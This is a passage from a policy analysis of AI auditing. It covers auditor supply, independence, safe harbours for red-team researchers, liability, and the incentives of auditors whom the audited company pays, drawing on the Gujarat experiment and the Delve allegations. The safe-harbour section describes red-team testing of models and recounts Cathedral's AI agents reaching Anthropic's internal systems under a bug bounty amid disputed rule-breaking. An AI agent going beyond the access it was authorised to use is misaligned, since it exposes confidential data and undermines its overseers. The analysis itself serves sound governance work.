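The study concludes that a jurisdiction such as the US could need hundreds of public auditors if AI remains a concentrated, high-risk industry. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of the US Food and Drug Administration's audit teams. The UK institute's staff numbers are roughly at the bottom of the study's range. If CAISI spent all its $11 million on staff at $200,000 each, it could employ 55 people.

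These estimates are very rough, as the study notes. The adjustment raises the figure for nuclear specialists from 40 to at least 1,250, and it relies on the AI industry's revenue, which is a poor guide to how many models need an audit. The study also describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure whether that division improves safety. It is stronger evidence that governments employ many people to run deep checks than that any particular number would be enough.

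It found that in several of the industries, including aviation, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually let private auditors take over some of the work. AI regulators that hand over all auditing at the start would miss that chance to learn what a good audit involves.

### Did Illinois require an audit too early?

Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The objection is largely right. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but accountants developed those standards for financial statements, and the standards don't explain how to judge a test of a model's hacking ability.

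Supporters of the law can argue that requiring audits will create a supply of auditors. Product testing is an encouraging precedent, since companies such as Underwriters Laboratories (UL), Bureau Veritas and SGS built large businesses by checking goods that buyers could not check themselves. Fathom values the global testing, inspection and certification industry at more than $400 billion. But it also says that recognised assurance professions took decades to develop, usually in response to crises. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the law's signing and the start of the audit requirement. The comparison with product testing is also imperfect because an AI system's behaviour varies more from day to day than that of a product such as a toaster.

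The supply of evaluators has started to respond to demand. Apollo Research became a company with outside investors because, as it explained in January, demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). However, its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations second among its research priorities, after the study of how scheming arises, and advertises a product that monitors coding agents. People who can audit an AI developer can also do research, build products or work for the developer, so more demand for their skills does not necessarily mean more audits.

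Demand can also attract unqualified auditors. Brown told Fathom that clients cannot tell which firms can do the work, and Brundage and colleagues warn that requirements covering too many companies could encourage auditors to produce many poor audits. They expect auditors to rely heavily on automation to keep up with demand. That would help a small workforce do more audits, but an auditor that used Larkmoor's model to examine Larkmoor's records would need some other way to check the model's answers.

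Delaying the requirement until the profession is ready would probably not work, because few firms will train auditors before anyone is buying audits. Illinois would do better to keep its start date and treat the first reports as limited evidence.

### Early attempts at professional rules

Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. They are METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio, Princeton's HAL group, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and AVERI, where Miles Brundage works. The forum has issued its first standard, AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues call such efforts promising but say they lag behind practice in older industries.

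Evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts with each developer separately. If all the forum's members insisted on the same minimum terms, Larkmoor could not use one member's weaker terms to bargain with another, but it could still hire a firm outside the forum. The founders come mostly from the AI-testing community and include no accounting firm or large certification company, so the forum will need outside help with the skills in the last two rows of the first table.

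Several groups want accreditation, which would give buyers more information than California's planned registry. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, which suits a field where one firm may be excellent at biology but know little about security. Fathom wants accreditation for both firms and individuals. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would fund evaluators as well as accredit them. Any accreditor will have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and some of its recruits will be judging former colleagues.

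Staff also move between evaluators and developers. The UK AI Security Institute says its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Such people know where a developer's weaknesses are likely to be, but they may find it harder to criticise former colleagues.

Evaluators moving to developers are a greater worry than the reverse, because developers pay more. An evaluator who hopes to work for Larkmoor has a reason not to embarrass it, even if the evaluator's employer takes no money from the company. Closer access may strengthen this incentive. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can learn things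 that a visitor would miss, but they also work every day alongside people who could offer them a job.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI developers and auditors, in either direction. In a field of 300 people, barring 30 recent developer employees from all audits would remove a tenth of the workforce. Barring them only from auditing their former employers would keep more auditors available, provided that rival developers trusted them with confidential information. A ban on joining a company soon after auditing it would protect independence more directly, but it might deter recruits who hope to move to a better-paid job at a developer after a few years as evaluators.

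## What legal protection do evaluators need, and when should they be liable?

An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result about Larkmoor may lose access to its models, face a lawsuit, or lose any chance of a job there. The risks depend on whether the evaluator had permission. A laboratory that Larkmoor hires has a contract that allows the tests but may also let Larkmoor decide what the laboratory publishes. A graduate student with an ordinary customer account has no such contract, and may break Larkmoor's terms of service just by asking the model to help with a break-in.

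### The risks of testing without permission

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and the US laws developers could use against independent researchers.

| Source of risk | How a researcher could run into it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Asking for forbidden content to see whether the model refuses | A ban or a lawsuit for breach of contract |
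| Account enforcement | Sending many requests that look like misuse | A ban, sometimes without explanation or appeal |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Using a system without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows | A lawsuit or, in some cases, prosecution |
| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Getting around a technical lock that controls access to copyrighted material, such as software | A lawsuit, or prosecution if the act was wilful and for profit |

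A ban is the most likely of these. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarised existing images. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and struggled to open new accounts because the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. A ban can also end a researcher's unrelated work on the same model. Researchers who download a model and run it themselves avoid this problem, which is one reason so many of them study Meta's Llama models.

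Lawsuits are less likely, but the law is unclear. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The ruling should help a student who asks forbidden questions through a normal account. It helps less when someone gets past a technical barrier, and the Court left open whether a written policy can also set the limits of access. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

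Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers only research into security flaws, so it doesn't clearly protect a student who tests whether Larkmoor's model gives worse medical advice to women.

Longpre and colleagues report that these risks lead some researchers to choose less sensitive subjects, share results only with close contacts, or wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who were still doing such research, so it cannot show how many others gave up.

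### Promising not to sue and not to ban

A safe harbour is a promise in law or contract that good-faith testing will not lead to lawsuits, prosecution or loss of access. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two voluntary commitments, one legal and one technical.

Under the legal safe harbour, Larkmoor would promise not to threaten or sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under copyright law and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, Larkmoor would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

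Larkmoor cannot bind prosecutors, however, and in some places generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines for responsible testing of illegal content and, where appropriate, to create their own safe harbours for it.

The technical safe harbour protects researchers' access. Larkmoor would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, let suspended researchers appeal, and reinstate those whose research turned out to be legitimate. It would also run an access programme with independent reviewers, who could not reject a project on the grounds that it might embarrass the company.

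In return, researchers would test only the systems that the rules cover, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's confidential data would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete any copies.

Criminals who claim to be researchers are not a serious problem for the legal promise, because a court or reviewer would decide afterwards whether they had followed the rules. A thief who used Larkmoor's model to break into a hospital would get no protection. Deciding whether to block an account is harder, because Larkmoor has to do it while the requests are still arriving, and 3,000 requests for help with a break-in look much the same from a student and a thief.

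Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profit groups vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Vetting would make Larkmoor's decisions easier, but it would favour researchers with well-known employers, and Larkmoor could limit its partners to friendly institutions. So the appeal process would still matter, especially for independent critics like the artist Midjourney suspended.

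### What has changed since the proposal

After reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although they found the wording ambiguous. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for broader protection.

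Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, reported that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. That finding comes from the 2024 review, so it isn't separate evidence that nothing had changed by 2025. The brief also noted that companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. By early 2025, some paid for reports of security bugs, but few strongly encouraged research into other kinds of harm.

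In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a proposed exemption from Section 1201 for research on bias and similar problems in generative AI, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The Office accepted that the research was important but thought the researchers' main difficulty was the companies' control over their own platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change. That reasoning strengthens the case for the technical safe harbour. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decisions are due in 2027.

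### Who decides what counts as good faith?

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws in return for payment. Anthropic had therefore given some permission in advance, but the two companies disagreed about whether Cathedral had behaved properly.

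A Chinese news report based on coverage in The Washington Post, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives both accounts. Cathedral reached data including meeting records, pay details and internal chats about advanced models. It said it had kept its access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. In a draft report, it called the result a warning to American companies that their defences had fallen far behind what attackers could do.

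Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its business systems, which held some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the models' weights or the code of its AI systems. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The company accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done.

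Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed the risk better. His assessment supports the value of the finding but doesn't prove that the researchers followed the rules.

Both companies also had something to gain from their own versions of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising, and Anthropic had its reputation to protect.

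The model rules from Longpre and colleagues would narrow the argument but not settle it. They require a researcher who finds confidential data to stop at once, which is stricter than keeping access to a minimum. Applying that rule would require knowing what Cathedral's agents opened, in what order, and when their supervisors found out. An agent can open hundreds of files before anyone reads the first alert, so companies that invite AI agents to test their systems should require complete activity logs and a way to stop the agents immediately.

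Somebody other than the two companies should then read the logs. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the developer is not the only one who decides whether an evaluator acted in good faith. Choosing a neutral reviewer before the test would be better for both sides than trading accusations in the press.

### How a contract can silence an evaluator

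An evaluator under contract with a developer is much less likely to face a hacking claim, as long as it stays within the agreed limits. The evaluator's main problem is that the developer helped write those limits. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the scope and timing of the work and whether the results are published.

Suppose a laboratory finds, a week before launch, that Larkmoor's model can complete most of the practice break-ins. Whether anybody outside the company hears about it could depend on clauses like these:

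| Subject | A clause that could bury the finding | A clause that would protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Larkmoor must approve every test | The laboratory may add tests when a result looks suspicious |
| Publication | Larkmoor must approve the report | Larkmoor has 30 days to correct errors and identify secrets, after which the laboratory may publish |
| Future access | Larkmoor may end access at any time, for any reason | Larkmoor may end access only for a listed breach, and must give its reasons in writing |
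| Urgent danger | All findings are confidential | The laboratory may warn a named authority immediately |
| Lawsuits | The laboratory pays for any loss its report causes Larkmoor | Larkmoor may not sue over conclusions reached in good faith |

A right to publish is the most important protection, but it needs limits. Larkmoor should be able to remove a working method of attack and point out factual mistakes. The contract should set a deadline, so that Larkmoor cannot delay a report indefinitely by finding more mistakes, and name someone to settle disputes about secrets. The laboratory should also be free to say that it carried out a test and that Larkmoor withheld the result, so that readers know something is missing.

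A laboratory that needs its next contract may not use even a strong right to publish. Larkmoor can punish it without saying so by inviting a different laboratory next time. Brundage and colleagues want developers to tell researchers what they may test and where to report problems, and to commit publicly to not retaliating. That commitment would help against an abrupt suspension, but a laboratory would struggle to prove that Larkmoor declined to renew its contract because of a bad report. Standard terms across the industry and a duty to disclose when and why an evaluator's access ended would make a pattern of such decisions easier to see.

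Compulsory audits reduce the problem, because the law can override a contract. In Illinois, Larkmoor will have to publish its auditor's report, although it may redact parts. The White House accord imposes no comparable duty, so the contracts that companies sign in December 2026 will largely determine what the public learns from assessments under the accord.

An evaluator's employees need protection too. A junior tester may believe that Larkmoor falsified its records and that the laboratory's managers are ignoring this to keep the client. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects developers' employees who work on serious risks, but it does not give an outside evaluator's staff the same protection. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader and protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. A contract that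 forbids all disclosure could still frighten a tester who doesn't know about these rights, so contracts should state plainly that staff may report suspected crimes and serious dangers to the authorities.

### When should an auditor pay for a mistake?

If an auditor approves Larkmoor's model without doing the tests, and the hospital group buys the model because of that approval, the group will want compensation from the auditor. Lawyers call auditors gatekeepers, meaning private parties that can hinder a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. The term comes from finance, where investors rely on auditors and investment banks to check what a company says about itself.

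In theory, a gatekeeper such as an auditor stays honest because it gains little from one client's misconduct and could lose its reputation with many others. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) explains that this incentive fails when outsiders cannot recognise a bad audit or when one client pays a large share of the fees. Liability gives the auditor another reason to be careful. Under negligence rules, auditors pay for harm only if they took less care than a competent auditor would have, whereas under strict liability they pay however careful they were.

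Suppose an additional check costs $100,000 and would lower the chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $500,000 in harm on average, so the auditor should do it. Under strict liability, the auditor would have to pay for every such loss, so it would choose to do the check without being told. Under negligence rules, a court would have to decide afterwards that a competent auditor would have done it. Strict liability is attractive mainly because it avoids the need for that judgment, which seems especially useful in a field where nobody has agreed on what competent auditors do.

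The difficulty with strict liability is that it could raise the price of an audit above what careful developers are willing to pay. Suppose nine out of ten developers are careful and have a 1% chance of causing a $200 million loss, while the tenth is reckless and has an 11% chance. The expected loss is $2 million for a careful developer and $22 million for the reckless one, or $4 million on average. An auditor that couldn't tell them apart would have to add $4 million to everyone's bill. Careful developers would pay twice what their own risk justified, and the reckless one would pay less than a fifth. If audits were voluntary, the careful developers might stop buying them.

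AI auditors cannot yet reliably distinguish the two, though a good auditor should be able to. Langenbucher thinks the standard objections to strict liability are stronger for AI than for finance, where neither US nor German law makes auditors strictly liable to investors. Financial auditors apply established rules to concepts such as "materiality", whereas AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. Many AI laws are vague and new, and an auditor may have to predict how a system will behave. Under strict liability, insurers would struggle to price the risk, and auditors afraid of being sued might demand expensive precautions with little benefit.

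She adds that the public is likely to read too much into a certificate, so strict liability could make an auditor pay for harm that it wasn't asked to prevent and didn't have the access to prevent. Many AI auditors are new firms with little reputation to lose, so some may find it profitable to attract clients by being lenient. That is a reason for some additional check on auditors, even if strict liability is the wrong one.

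Langenbucher proposes accreditation, rules on independence, and two layers of disclosure. Auditors would publish their general methods, and each client would receive a short certificate or score that explained what the auditor had tested. She accepts that publishing methods could deprive auditors of a competitive advantage and lock in standards before they are mature.

Her case against strict liability is convincing where the auditor had to make a difficult judgment, but much less relevant where an auditor runs 20 practice break-ins and reports 200. That report misstates the auditor's own work, so a court can recognise that it is false without deciding what makes an AI system safe.

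### Protecting auditors without abandoning victims

Better rules for auditors would not compensate people whom a bad audit had already harmed. The hospital group has no contract with the auditor, which can make a negligence claim difficult. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender could not sue accountants for negligence, although the lender could still sue for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The same concern applies on a much larger scale to the auditor of an AI model with a hundred million users.

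European law is not much clearer. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but it doesn't specify whether the insurance must cover injured third parties. Langenbucher thinks the insurance more likely covers claims from the provider that hired the notified body. The EU's revised product liability rules let victims sue the maker of defective software, but not the body that certified it. That leaves certifiers' liability to national law, which differs between countries. French and German courts, for example, disagreed on whether the certifier TÜV Rheinland was liable for faulty breast implants.

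Expanding liability too far would also hurt the public. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors could face claims out of proportion to their fees. An auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. It might also fear that Larkmoor would sue if an honest report lowered the company's share price. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors who follow established best practice, without granting blanket immunity or creating a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

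Such a gap could easily appear if legislators protected both sides separately, with one law shielding developers that pass an audit and another shielding auditors that act in good faith. The hospital group would then have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers a broad shield in return for a shallow audit. They think a shield is most justified when users deliberately misuse a model in a way that best practices could not have prevented. California's SB 813 is more cautious, since it makes an audit relevant evidence in court without giving the developer immunity.

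An auditor needs more protection from the developer than from the public. Larkmoor, the developer, can afford lawyers and knows immediately when a report is critical, while the victims of a lenient report may never learn what the auditor missed. If both could sue on equal terms, the auditor would usually be safer approving the model. The law should therefore bar developers from suing over good-faith criticism but let injured outsiders sue an auditor for negligence in the work it reported doing. The auditor could fairly limit these claims by listing in its report what it couldn't examine.

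A cap on damages would make the remaining risk easier to insure, but it should not protect auditors that lied or were grossly negligent. Germany has similar caps on financial auditors' liability to their own clients, which it raised and then removed for gross negligence. Even so, an auditor could not pay for a major disaster. A loss of $1 billion, the threshold for property damage in the Illinois law, equals the fees from 1,000 audits at $1 million each. Most of the compensation would have to come from the developer and its insurers, so a law that protects auditors should not reduce the developer's liability.

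## What changes when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor?

An auditor faces liability for a false report only if someone discovers it, which may take years. A developer can reward a lenient auditor much sooner by hiring it again. Under the Illinois law and the White House accord, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. A provider that needs an EU certificate may choose among the notified bodies. Evidence from other fields suggests that this arrangement makes auditors more lenient. In an experiment in India, auditors reported far more honestly when someone other than the audited company chose, paid and checked them.

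### When does a false report pay?

Suppose an auditor finds a serious breach at Larkmoor, which will change auditors if the report mentions it. The auditor gains from a false clean report if:

F > p × L

F is the value of the business the auditor keeps by lying, p is the chance that someone exposes the lie, and L is what the auditor then loses in fines, damages and other clients.

Suppose an auditor earns a $10 million fee if it lies for the company and loses $100 million if it is caught. Lying is profitable at a 1% chance of being caught, when the expected loss is $1 million, but not at 20%, when it is $20 million. The break-even chance is 10%, the fee divided by the loss.

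| Reform | Effect on the model | With these numbers, starting from p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns the auditor | F falls, because leniency no longer wins the next contract | Lying stops paying once F is below $1 million |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | F falls, because the developer can't pay more for a better report | The same |
| Another team back-checks the work | p rises | At 20%, lying costs more than it gains |
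| Heavier fines, or loss of accreditation | L rises | L would have to exceed $1 billion |
| A bonus for accuracy | L rises, because an exposed auditor also loses the bonus | Little effect unless p rises too |

The model leaves out the money an auditor saves by skipping work. Suppose a thorough audit of Larkmoor costs $2 million more than a superficial one. If a public body assigns the auditor and pays a flat fee, F may be zero, but the auditor still saves $2 million by doing a superficial audit and issuing a clean report. A 1% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of only $1 million, which is too small to deter it, so assignment needs to be combined with back-checks.

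L also can't exceed what the firm is worth. A firm worth $15 million can't lose $100 million, so even with a 50% chance of exposure, its expected loss is at most $7.5 million, which is less than the $10 million it gains.

The model also quantifies Langenbucher's point that reputation restrains an auditor less when one client pays a large share of its fees. If an auditor has 100 equal clients and all of them would leave after a scandal, it would lose 100 times what it gains from pleasing one of them, so a chance of exposure just above 1% is enough to keep it honest. For an auditor whose only clients are the six companies in the White House accord, the chance would have to be about 17%.

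### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Its High Court introduced them because state inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator.

Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings, despite strict rules. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, but taking the readings at a typical textile plant cost about $800. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use, and industry went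 to court to abolish the audits on the grounds that the regulator ignored them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, into the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the usual rules. The new system had four parts:

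- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant, enough to cover the readings and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

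Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants audited under the usual rules, where auditors didn't expect anyone to repeat their readings. The table compares the two systems. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Result | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
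| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have preferred figures just under the limit because these showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. They also reported such figures for some much cleaner plants, probably because making up a number was cheaper than measuring one.

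The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but didn't end them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at plants in the new one. This is the most useful finding for designing an audit system, because it means the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In Gujarat, at least, most of the bias disappeared when the incentives changed. This is some evidence against an older argument, which Duflo and colleagues discuss, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

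Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual rules. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

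The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up, since the regulator rarely punished them severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases with readings up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases with readings over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, so honest auditing changed behaviour where a bad report led to a serious penalty.

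The researchers tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, or whether back-checks alone would have worked. Two comparisons hint that accuracy pay and back-checks each had an effect. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. And after a back-check at one plant under the usual rules, auditors reported more accurately at their other plants under those rules, presumably because they realised it could happen again. But neither comparison was randomised, and other changes at the time could explain them.

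*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers, describes a second arm of the project, which increased government inspections from about two to four per plant each year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. More checking, even by the government, is apparently not enough by itself. The researchers thought that penalties were still too many steps away from an inspection.

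The new audits cost roughly $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, according to a tentative estimate that relies on several strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if it had gone on longer. About 30% of plants evaded the process each year by not submitting an audit, with no clear difference between the systems.

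### Bond ratings, car tests and factory audits

Three studies from other fields found the same kind of bias. None was an experiment, so each leaves room for other explanations.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared how two credit rating agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, rated nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Until 1974, investors paid S&P for its ratings, while Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. S&P then began charging issuers too. Its ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid, and rose to match Moody's once issuers paid.

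S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit. This points to a conflict of interest, rather than to higher ratings justified by better information that issuers gave S&P once they were its clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent study, by Strobl and Xia (2011), that compares an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

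Competition can make the problem worse. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state restricted prices, so leniency was one of the few ways a station could attract drivers. Places with many testing stations may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but the lost customers make their explanation plausible. Attracting more firms to AI auditing would relieve the shortage of staff, but it would also give developers more choice of lenient auditors.

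In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when someone else did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before, and more when they were better trained. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a returning auditor may find problems already fixed, so these differences probably overstate the bias somewhat.

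### Can anyone back-check an AI audit?

An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment at the same pipe. Some results in an AI audit can be repeated in a similar way, but the audit also includes many judgments for which no measuring instrument exists.

| Part of Larkmoor's audit | Can a second team repeat it? |
|---|---|
| The model completed 30 of 200 practice break-ins | Yes, if Larkmoor keeps the same version, tools and settings |
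| Staff ran the tests before the release | Yes, from dated records, unless someone altered them |
| The tests were hard enough | Partly, since two experts may disagree in good faith |
| The safety chief could really have stopped the release | Hardly, since the second team would be asking the same people to remember the same events |

Even a repeatable test gives slightly different results each time. If the second team counted 38 successful break-ins instead of 30, that wouldn't show the auditor had lied, because chance alone often produces a gap that large. If it counted 70, the auditor would need to explain the difference. A penalty or bonus for accuracy should therefore depend on many results, as it did in Gujarat, where the formula averaged across nine pollutants.

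Checking a random 20% of six companies means checking about one a year, so an auditor could reasonably expect to escape scrutiny for several years. Repeating a random 20% of the tests in every audit would be much better. If an auditor reports 100 test results and has invented ten of them, a second team that repeats 20 of the tests has a 90% chance of picking at least one invented result. But the people who can do this work are scarce. If six thorough audits took 60 full-time staff, as the earlier estimate suggested, repeating a fifth of the work would take about 12 more.

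Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits, because a specialist in biology can't replace a specialist in security, whereas Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms doing similar work. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointing auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. For AI, a public body could choose at random among the few qualified teams without a conflict of interest, for a three-year term.

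The biggest difference between Gujarat and Illinois is the penalties. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and the worst polluters responded to that threat. Illinois can fine a developer a few million dollars but can't stop a release. Even an accurate audit report might therefore change very little at Larkmoor, unless customers or insurers react to it. The explanation of why auditors skew their reports still applies to AI, because it depends on who can dismiss the auditor.

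### The allegations against Delve

A recent dispute in the software industry involves audits more like those AI developers will undergo. Delve, a startup founded in 2023 and once valued at $300 million, promised that its software would get companies through security audits in days. Its main product helped them obtain a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. Software buyers often ask for one before signing a contract.

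In March 2026, a former client of the company Delve, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions and that willing audit firms signed them. The evidence came from a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left open to the public, which linked to hundreds of draft reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. This figure shows only that the reports shared a passage, although some later accounts implied that they were identical throughout.

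Of the 494 reports, 259 were of a type that requires the auditor to test whether controls worked over several months. According to DeepDelver, all 259 gave identical test conclusions, including the same missing word. All reported no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. Even if each client had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 would do so is about two in a million. Some drafts contained the auditor's final opinion before the client had described its own systems.

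Delve's chief executive told clients that the allegations were false and their reports valid. The company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and has maintained that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. In a video on 3 April, the founders described the affair as "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and accused the writer of fabricating claims and selecting screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

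Templates can explain why many reports describe a firewall in the same words, but they don't explain well why reports give identical results for tests that an auditor was supposed to carry out separately at each company. The leaked documents were drafts, though, and an auditor could in principle have done the tests and corrected the text before signing. Patrick McKenzie, host of the podcast Complex Systems, said in *Delve into compliance theatre* that he found the allegations credible.

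The startup accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, and several clients have announced they are moving to competitors. Later developments are less certain. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by the whistleblowing software vendor WeMoral, reports that a class action against Delve began in California on 21 April. It also reports that the US accounting profession's peer review body told reviewers to look for identical testing across different clients. Neither the lawsuit nor the instruction to reviewers would establish that Delve's reports were false.

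If the allegations are true, they fit the incentive model well, except that an audit firm that gets its clients through a software platform has to please the platform as well as the client. If the platform sends it 200 clients a year, failing one of them could put all 200 fees at risk, so F is much larger than a single fee. DeepDelver claims that nearly all of Delve's recent clients went to two audit firms.

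Delve's clients had their own reasons not to ask questions. DeepDelver admits that their company accepted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it wanted the certificate and had no time to rewrite them. When the company threatened to go elsewhere, Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included. Many large customers never read the resulting report. Others asked for the evidence behind it, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't provide any.

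Comparing the reports that one auditor writes for different clients is an easy way to check the auditor's work, since it requires no access to any client's systems. But whoever does the comparing needs the reports, and California's new law sends an AI audit report only to the audited company, so a copied report might go unnoticed until a leak. The state could collect the reports in confidence and search them for repeated test results. Buyers can also do some checking themselves. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to confirm that their auditor designed its own tests, and to pick five to ten controls at random and see whether the evidence for them exists.

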